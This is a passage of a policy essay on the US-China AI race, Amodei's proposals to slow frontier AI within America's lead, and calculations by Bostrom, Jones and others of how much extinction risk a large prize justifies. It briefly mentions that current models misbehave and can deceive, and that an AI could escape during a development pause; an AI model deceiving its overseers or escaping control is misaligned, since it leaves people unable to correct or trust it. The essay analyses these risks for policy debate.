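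Even if every step of the argument holds, it only counts against the United States slowing down alone. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) treats Chinese restraint as the thing to secure if America slows. According to Noahpinion, Beijing is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Bessent himself announced a dialogue with China in November, covering how each side tests advanced models and what they tell each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

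### What the race has been used to justify

Chip controls follow most directly from the argument. Anthropic wants the United States to spend more on catching smugglers and to close the loophole that, as of May 2026, let Chinese companies rent banned chips in foreign data centers. It defends the controls by citing Chinese executives who say the controls have held their companies back. It responds to the worry that controls will push China to make its own chips by saying that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls existed.

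Anthropic says its quarrel is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people. But the controls may also slow medical research in China. They hold back Anthropic's competitors too, which is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't refute the company's argument.

The Action Plan uses the race as an argument against state AI laws. It tells federal agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, on the grounds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". It says Washington should still respect "prudent laws", though federal officials would presumably decide which laws are prudent. The race is a reason to override a law only if the law slows down something the race depends on. That would cover a state order to AI companies to stop training new models, but not a rule on how landlords use AI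 to screen tenants. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman says he suspects that in the United States the race is more "a rationalization of policy" after the fact, which seems apt here.

The case for a national project goes further. The commission wanted the secretary of defense to give AI the government's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders with that rating before others. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading AI companies, partly because he thought their security was so poor that China could steal whatever they discovered. According to the Cipher Brief, the Pentagon declared in its January 2026 AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly.

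Sabotage is the most extreme measure. Aschenbrenner predicts in a footnote that countries will have a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence before it gives the enemy a permanent advantage. He doesn't recommend sabotage, and China would have the same incentive as the United States.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend the threat of sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They argue that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centers if necessary. They hope this expectation will deter states from trying, much as fear of retaliation has prevented nuclear war. Wang's emphasis had changed since January 2025, when, as Transformer recounts, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By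 March he and his co-authors were warning that an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite attack.

Threats of this kind work best when a country can tell who attacked it and why. Mueller observes that cyberattacks and other sabotage can stay secret, which makes them hard to deter by promising retaliation. He suggests that governments could also protect their data centers better, or share technology to reassure rivals and give them less reason to attack. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, would allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a state that had broken clear safety standards. A government could then avoid an attack by meeting the standards, without giving up its lead.

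## The case for building AI but slowing within the lead

Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to get about two years ahead of China and to use part of that time to make AI safe. Dario Amodei has worked out a similar idea in more detail. He accepts the promises of abundance and strategic advantage, so he wants the democracies to stay ahead. But he also thinks that whoever is ahead can slow down without losing the lead, and should do so now.

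### From an alliance to a slowdown

In 2024 Amodei was mainly concerned with getting the lead. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed an "entente strategy", an early version of the coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay. The coalition would build AI quickly, use it to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported the coalition. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits.

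*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mostly about danger. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would want to know what these people intended, who might use them to seize power, and what would happen to other people's jobs. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported that Amodei also counted AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

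In the same essay he called AI such a "glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. Popper had worried that a splendid goal would excuse coercion, whereas Amodei worried that this one would make everybody unwilling to stop. At the time he more or less counted himself among them. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He saw room only for a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the time gained to be careful.

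He also had a more Popperian reason for holding back, since rules often backfire and the people who doubt the danger might be right. He wrote that governments should "intervene as surgically as possible", and he rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake. He thought governments should take stronger measures only if there was "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

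By September he was convinced that the speed-up in AI research and the agent swarm's cyberattacks were that evidence. He told CBS News that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign".

Amodei still thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 were wrong at the time, and asks what they would have done with the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research but a weaker one about politics, because laws, inspectors and treaties take years to set up, and a government could have started on them in 2023 without any interesting models to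 study.

### Three steps and five principles

The plan from September has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside experts roughly the access that its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
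3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, since a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Puel observes that no AI company had made such commitments alone before, but calls them modest.

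In November Amodei proposed turning much of this into law, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would limit how fast AI could improve AI. The last principle is pacing, under which he favors blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The government could stop a company from releasing a model, and even from training one or using it internally.

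The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each AI builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He sees no harm in companies using AI for chores such as filtering data, which they have done for years. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period.

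Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what these delays would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. On that generous assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A six-week delay to one large training run, with other research continuing, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the effect of a delay depends heavily on what a company stops doing, because research that continues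 during a pause in training can make up most of the lost time.

### What six months or three would buy

As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing by more would put China ahead.

Suppose American companies working at full speed would build a dangerous system in January 2028, and Chinese companies would build it in July. The American companies could then spend up to six more months making it safe. If the Chinese companies would build it in April, the American companies would have three months. They can spend the time all at once or gradually. If they work at two thirds of full speed while the Chinese companies don't slow down, they lose one month of their lead every three months.

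| | Six-month lead | Three-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest delay before China catches up | 6 months | 3 months |
| Lead left after a delay of 2 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Lead left after a delay of 3.5 to 5 months | 1 to 2.5 months | None; China is 0.5 to 2 months ahead |
| Time at two-thirds speed before China catches up | 18 months | 9 months |

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay automating AI research by two months and automating most office work by three and a half to five months. A country with a three-month lead could therefore adopt the waiting period and still automate AI research first, but it would lose its lead before automating most office work. Amodei also wants the democracies to remain ahead, so they can't use up their whole lead.

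Neither lead is as long as a year, and he thinks two years might be needed. The rest of the time has to come from China arriving later, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to wait. This is why he calls for a slowdown and also asks Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he backed three bills on the subject.

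The table assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models, they will have less to copy when the Americans slow down, and the lead will last longer than the table implies. If they steal an unreleased model, the lead may suddenly disappear.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. The United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI, which Anthropic also calls the most important ingredient. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once both have equally good AI. The American company could then work at little more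 than half speed without losing ground, and this would not use up its advantage the way waiting uses up a six-month lead.

Parrack adds that slowing down may set developers back less than it seems to, because rushing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release.

If Parrack is right, Amodei's limit is too strict. But the American advantage lasts only while export controls work and American companies can protect their models from theft. They are not currently on track to protect them from a determined state. China could also pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, and then no single American company would be as far ahead.

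### The trouble with measuring a lead

The size of the American lead depends on what one measures, and Bauschard complains that Amodei never says which kind of lead he means. Even a lead in models can be brief, since an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company might release a better one in October.

This gap in the argument is also a practical problem for a policy of slowing within the lead, because somebody has to decide when the lead has run out. Companies can cite whichever ranking supports the pace they want, so one that wants to speed up can cite the ranking that has China closest. Computing power is easier to count than model quality, so a limit based on Parrack's measure would leave companies less room to choose a convenient ranking.

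It would not help with Bauschard's other concern, how China sees the lead. If the American lead is large, Chinese leaders might think they are running out of time to act, and might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Letting the gap shrink could make this a little less likely, since a country that is slowing down doesn't look as if it is about to win. Tighter chip controls, which Amodei wants along with a slowdown, would probably have the opposite effect.

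### Whether safety can wait for a few months

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy soon after Amodei proposed it. In "The Hopium Wars" (2024), he argued that the world was closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He therefore called the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He wanted the United States and China, each out of self-interest, to forbid their own companies to build AGI and to pursue AI's benefits with narrower systems that people could control.

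If nobody can control the winner's AI, it doesn't matter much that a democracy built it. The entente strategy offered no good solution to this problem because it called for building quickly. Slowing within the lead is a partial solution because it gives researchers more time to work on control. Amodei also disputes Tegmark's premise that nobody could control the AI. In January he wrote that people who predict inevitable disaster mistake a "vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out wrong. He argued that models learn many humanlike traits from human writing and needn't become single-minded seekers of power. But he considers them unpredictable, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

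Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to examine the claim closely, but not to reject it. Both Amodei's claim and Tegmark's claim that control will arrive too late are forecasts.

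Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. On that view, a six-month lead is little better than a three-month one. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without losing, and also try to slow China down.

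This fallback is close to Amodei's own plan. Amodei and Lifland also seem to agree on what would be acceptable if China joined in. Amodei still rejected a pause in November, but *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December he supported one on condition that it included a verifiable freeze in China. So they mainly disagree about who should stop first. A three-month American pause during negotiations would use up a three-month lead. Amodei evidently thinks that is too much to give up for a signal China might ignore. Lifland sees less to lose, because he doesn't believe a few months' lead would make AI safe anyway.

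*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also places the difficulty abroad and is comparatively optimistic about domestic rules. But it warns against assuming that governments will never make extraordinary efforts, since political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. If political will does grow, a country that has already trained inspectors and written standards can act sooner.

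### The interests of a market leader

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting a company head decide how fast the industry should go. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in September, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay its sale of shares. Karpf thinks all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already runs the kinds of tests it wants the government to require of everyone. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

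Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Without that enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asks who will pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

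The November essay addresses part of this concern. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and to let the government block a model. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the rules. A company that only wanted to regulate itself would be unlikely to ask for that. But a law doesn't keep evaluators from wanting better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect unless it also sets their pay or makes them wait before joining those companies.

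The commercial argument is not clear-cut. Anthropic's competitors also welcomed the call to slow down, which would be strange if it helped only the leader. But companies in an expensive race can all gain by agreeing to compete less, whether or not the public gains, so their agreement is poor evidence that the plan is good. The rules also burden different companies. Compulsory testing is easiest for a large company that already does it, while a waiting period probably hinders the leader most, because the leader can't use its best model to build the next one. Someone who suspects Amodei's motives could reasonably support a long waiting period and examine the other rules more closely.

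### A limit that keeps both sides moving

Anthropic has always justified being in the lead by what Amodei calls a race to the top. When new employees choose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in it. He says this works best from the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best company's safety is inadequate. Since Amodei says the method still works to some extent from second place, Anthropic could presumably drop back a little and keep part of the benefit.

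The limit has a similar effect between countries. If each country may slow only by the size of its lead, then China, which has no lead, may not slow at all. As China continues at full speed, the American lead shrinks, and the United States has to speed up again. Even if both governments follow the rule, it can only slow the race for a while. Ending the race would take an agreement, or China being unable to keep up.

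Amodei's plan seeks both a wider American lead in AI and eventual cooperation with China, and Chinese critics say that these goals conflict. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it.

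During the Cold War the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it, so wanting to do both isn't absurd. But the Soviet Union had about as many missiles as the United States when it agreed to those limits, so the limits didn't leave it permanently behind. Amodei would be asking China to accept limits while it was behind, in a deal with the country trying to keep it there. In 2024 he offered a share of the benefits to make such a bargain attractive. The September plan covers chips in much more detail than what China would get in return.

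## How much risk a large prize can justify

Barnett would gladly accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the danger, and Lifland expects that to take much longer. Simple arithmetic shows that the size of the prize matters a great deal to whether anyone should ever build advanced AI, but much less to whether to wait.

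### Building or never building

Let the world as it is be worth 1, a disaster that kills everyone 0, and success V. If the chance of disaster is p, building has an expected value of (1 − p) × V, and never building has a value of 1. Building is therefore better when

p < 1 − 1/V

If success would make the world twice as good, V is 2 and building is worth a risk of up to 50%. If V is 10, the limit is 90%, and if V is 100, it is 99%. The limit approaches 100% as V grows, which illustrates Berlin's worry about a limitless goal.

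But the inequality compares building now with never building. Although Torres wants a permanent ban, most people who want to slow AI down would like somebody to build it later.

### Building now or later

Suppose that waiting cuts the risk from p to q but costs a fraction d of the prize, for instance because some people die before they can enjoy it. Building now is worth (1 − p) × V, and building later is worth (1 − q) × (1 − d) × V. V appears on both sides, so it cancels, and waiting wins when

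(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p

If p is 20%, q is 10% and d is 5%, waiting scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and building at once scores 0.80. Waiting is better whether success would make the world twice as good or a million times as good. An end to disease may be worth a 20% risk, but that doesn't justify taking a 20% risk when a 10% risk is available.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Waiting reduces the risk. If q equals p, waiting only loses part of the prize.
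- Whoever is deciding can choose the date. A rival who builds anyway could undo the benefit of waiting.
- The estimate of d covers everything that could go wrong in the meantime, including a war, a pandemic or a temporary ban that nobody ever lifts.
- Nothing is worse than everybody dying. If AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude, that outcome should count as less than 0. Waiting then looks even better, provided it makes servitude less likely too.
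- The time spent waiting has no value of its own. People would in fact go on living their ordinary lives, so this slightly understates the case for waiting.

Nobody knows p or q, but for short delays the answer depends mostly on the difference between them, so people don't need to know either precisely.

### What a year costs the people now alive

For people now alive, the main harm from waiting is that some of them will die. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts deaths in 2026 at about 63.6 million. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), so about 0.8% die each year. If everyone who dies during a year's delay loses the whole prize, and nobody else loses anything, d is 0.8%. The table shows how far the risk must fall during that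 year to make up for that loss.

| Risk if built now | Risk a year later must be below | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 80% |

At a risk of 20%, lowering the risk by about two thirds of a percentage point is enough to justify a year's delay. The ten-point reduction that Barnett mentioned is about fifteen times that. If Amodei is right about what researchers could do in a year or two, waiting is clearly better for people alive today, even without counting future generations.

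If the risk is below 0.8%, however, no improvement in safety can justify a year's delay, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay. Someone can consistently argue for speed, without exaggerating the prize, if they think AI is about that safe, or if they think it is dangerous but that an extra year would teach researchers almost nothing.

The figure of 0.8% is probably too high in one respect, because it assumes that AI would save everyone from the day it arrived, and cures take years to test and distribute. But it also leaves out people's impatience, which may make it too low. Economists often assume that people value a benefit a few percent less for each year they have to wait. At 3% a year, d rises to almost 4%. If the risk is 20%, a year of delay must then lower it by about three percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of two thirds of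 a point.

### When future generations count

Future people might enjoy the prize too. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

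Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize the total amount of happiness should make safety "priority number one, two, three and four", even though so large a prize seems an overwhelming reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the inequality, d is then roughly one in a billion for a one-year delay.

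The prize in this argument is far bigger than anything Altman promises, and it supports far more patience because it would last so long that starting late would lose hardly any of it. Its size makes no difference, since V still cancels. A company with a two-year lead over its competitors is in a very different position, because it might lose half of what it hopes to gain if it delays by a year.

The conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet as much as people who do. Many people reject that, and Popper would not have accepted misery now for the sake of future people, however many there might be. In the same paper, Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. He expected this to favor faster technological progress, but didn't work out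 how much faster.

### Bostrom's sums for existing people

He worked it out 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. He thinks developing it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway.

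He first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. Building it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97%. This follows from the first inequality, with V equal to 1,400/40, or 35. If AI added only 20 years, V would be 1.5 and the limit would be 33%.

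Bostrom told a critic that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is acceptable. Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10%, the best time to launch is after about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and after a little over nine years when it starts at 50%.

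Slower progress in safety doesn't always justify a longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove only 0.1% of what remains each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. If they remove 90% a year, the best choice is to wait less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. The best wait is longest when the rate of progress is between these two.

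Bostrom also asks what happens if the prize is infinite. Suppose that people die at a rate m and the risk falls at a rate r. A short further wait adds about r × p to the chance of success, and costs about m × (1 − p). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

p > m/(m + r)

V doesn't appear here either, so even for an infinite prize, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below this ratio. If people are impatient, their discount rate is added to m in both places.

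Bostrom's value for m, the annual death rate, is questionable, and the result depends heavily on it. He sets it at 2.5% because people who die at that constant rate live another 40 years on average. But only about 0.8% of people die each year, since most of the world is fairly young and most of the deaths come later. His rate gives roughly the right number of remaining years overall but far too many deaths in the next decade, which is when people would die because of the wait. With progress of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above 19% using his figure, but above about 7% using the real death rate.

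In the example with a 20% risk, replacing the assumed death rate of 2.5% with the real rate of 0.8% lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years. That is slightly too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages. The death rate rises slowly at first, though, so the right answer is much closer to ten years than to eight months. But if people discount the future by 3% a year and expect life after AI to be vastly better than life now, launching at once is best at a 20% risk, even with the real death rate.

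The results also depend on how selfish people are. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Another reader objected that the existing people in Bostrom's model care only about their own lives, while real people also care what happens to their children and to humanity. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thinks it deserves enough weight to be worth working out.

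His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that he would move quickly until AGI exists and then pause, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. Amodei made a similar argument when he said that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. The advice works only if somebody can recognize AGI when it arrives and stop there. A company that has spent years learning to go fast, and whose investors are waiting for a return, may find that hard. The pause itself would also be dangerous if the AI could escape during testing.

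Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, exempt the military, drive the work into secrecy, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips could also keep improving during the pause, making AI advance dangerously fast once it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. In the arithmetic, they mean that q might be no lower than p, or that d might be much larger than an estimate based on the death rate.

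### Why wealth justifies less risk than long life

The prize Bostrom considers is mostly extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for extra wealth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly additional wealth stops making people better off.

He measures the value of a year of life by a standard formula. If c is what a person consumes in a year, then

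u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Death is worth 0, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. γ (gamma) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which rises without limit as c grows. When γ is greater than 1, the value of a year can never exceed ū, however rich a person gets.

Jones sets ū by looking at what Americans pay to avoid danger. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2 and consumption, c, is measured so that the average American's is 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c, and a year of life today is worth 6. Doubling a person's consumption raises this to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and even infinite wealth raises it only to 7.

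So V can't be more than 7/6, and the first inequality gives a limit of about 14%. Jones's limit is half of that, 7.1%, because ordinary economic growth would eventually bring people much of the way to the ceiling without AI. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that he finds worth taking in various cases. He assumes that without AI, growth would be 2% a year and life expectancy would be 100 years.

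| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | The same, with lives twice as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Doubling the length of life justifies a much larger risk, because it adds good years instead of making each year slightly better, so it doesn't run into the ceiling. Jones describes longer life and the risk of extinction as being "in the same units". The largest justifiable risk is below 50%, even though lives are twice as long, because he gives less weight to years in the distant future.

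The promise of abundance therefore combines wealth and longer lives, which justify very different risks. For a typical American, cheap energy and robot servants might be worth a risk of a few percent. Only much longer lives could justify a risk of 25% or 30%, and the evidence for AI's benefits is still weakest in medicine. Enthusiasts who promise both but defend a high risk by pointing to the wealth are relying on the weaker argument.

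Wealth matters much more to poor people. In the same formula, with γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2 to someone who consumes a fifth of the American average. Raising that value to 7 would justify a risk of up to 71% by the first inequality. But this again compares AI with staying poor for ever. Ordinary growth, known medicines and money from richer countries could also make such a person much better off without risking anyone's life.

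Jones's limits apply to a choice between building AI now and never building it, and he notes that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model, and a corrected version of the code showed that some pause was best in some cases.

When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the limit for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because there is more future to lose. If lives also get longer, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. This rise is strange, because somebody who cared that much about later generations would normally wait for a safer way to give them longer lives, but Jones doesn't include that third option.

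### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

When the value of a prize has no ceiling, maximizing expected value can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a big enough prize outweighs any ordinary good. Suppose a government can either save a million lives for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Virgo Supercluster with people. Bostrom's figures imply that about 10²³ people could live there at once. The project's expected value is 10¹⁴ lives, a hundred million times as many as the government could save for certain. The project would still have a far higher expected value if its odds were a thousand times lower.

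The same reasoning can justify building AI that will almost certainly kill everyone. If V is a million, the first inequality allows a risk of 99.9999%. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. He calls this "unappealing" and points out that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

A large prize can also justify almost any precaution. If one percentage point less risk is worth ten million years of delay, then a one-in-a-billion reduction justifies a year's delay, during which more than 60 million people would die. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who worries a great deal about AI, has long been uneasy about this kind of calculation. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million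 lives. He wrote in 2016 that he would be very uneasy if politicians took this claim literally.

One way to avoid this problem is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones does. This works well for one person's consumption, since a tenth house adds little to a billionaire's life. A ceiling on the total value of all lives is harder to defend. If the world is already close to that ceiling, saving another million people adds almost no value, which seems wrong.

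Another way out is to ignore very small probabilities, but people need to take some of them seriously because many small risks can add up to a large one. A factory with a one-in-a-million chance each day of poisoning a city will probably do so within a few thousand years, and a country with a thousand such factories can expect it within a few years. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that any theory must accept at least one of three uncomfortable results: it sometimes risks everything for a tiny chance of a huge gain, sometimes refuses a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or ranks options inconsistently.

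The dispute about AI mostly doesn't depend on solving this. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction isn't a fanatic for wanting to reduce it, just as it isn't fanatical to take pills for a 10% chance of a heart attack. The problem arises when somebody admits that a plan will almost certainly fail, or that a precaution will almost certainly make no difference, but still justifies it by the size of the stakes. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion chance of benefit from a one-in-a-billion chance of harm. A moratorium adopted for so small a chance of benefit could just as easily increase the risk, for example by pushing research into the military.

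One useful check is to divide the claimed prize by a thousand and see whether the conclusion still holds. The case for building at a 99% risk then fails, but the case for taking a year to cut a 20% risk to 10% still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

### Who may accept the risk for others

A patient with heart disease can read the surgeon's figures and refuse the operation. If a company launches a superintelligence, everyone bears the risk, including those who refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, because it would amount to a ban. But he thinks whoever launches a superintelligence should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

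Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. They can, and a patient can give better-informed consent when someone has estimated the risks and benefits. But an average can't replace consent, because the same gamble suits some people and not others. Bostrom himself says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. In Jones's model, a person with a γ (risk aversion) of 1.01 would accept a 35% risk for rapid growth, while a person with a γ of 3 would refuse anything above 1.9%.

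An average also doesn't show who gets the prize. Suppose only one person in ten could afford the treatment that lets people live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the first inequality would allow a risk of up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit.

The people who decide when to launch are likely to be among the winners. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain more than their share of profit and glory. Using an earlier model of the same choice, Binder found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. An aging billionaire with a large stake in an AI company might therefore sincerely and correctly calculate that launching now is best for them, when most other people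 would be better off waiting.

Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would think it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, and the answers would probably depend on the wording. A cancer patient might answer differently from a student. But if he is even roughly right, anyone who goes ahead with AI on the basis of Bostrom's figures has to claim to know other people's interests better than those people do. Häggström accepts some paternalism, but he objects to this kind.

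People impose some risks on each other without asking. Airliners fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it, and a few planes crash. Most people accept this because the risk is very small, nearly everybody benefits from air travel, elected governments set the rules, and the airline has to compensate the victims. Launching an AI system with a 10% risk of extinction would fail the first and last of these conditions, because the risk is large and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

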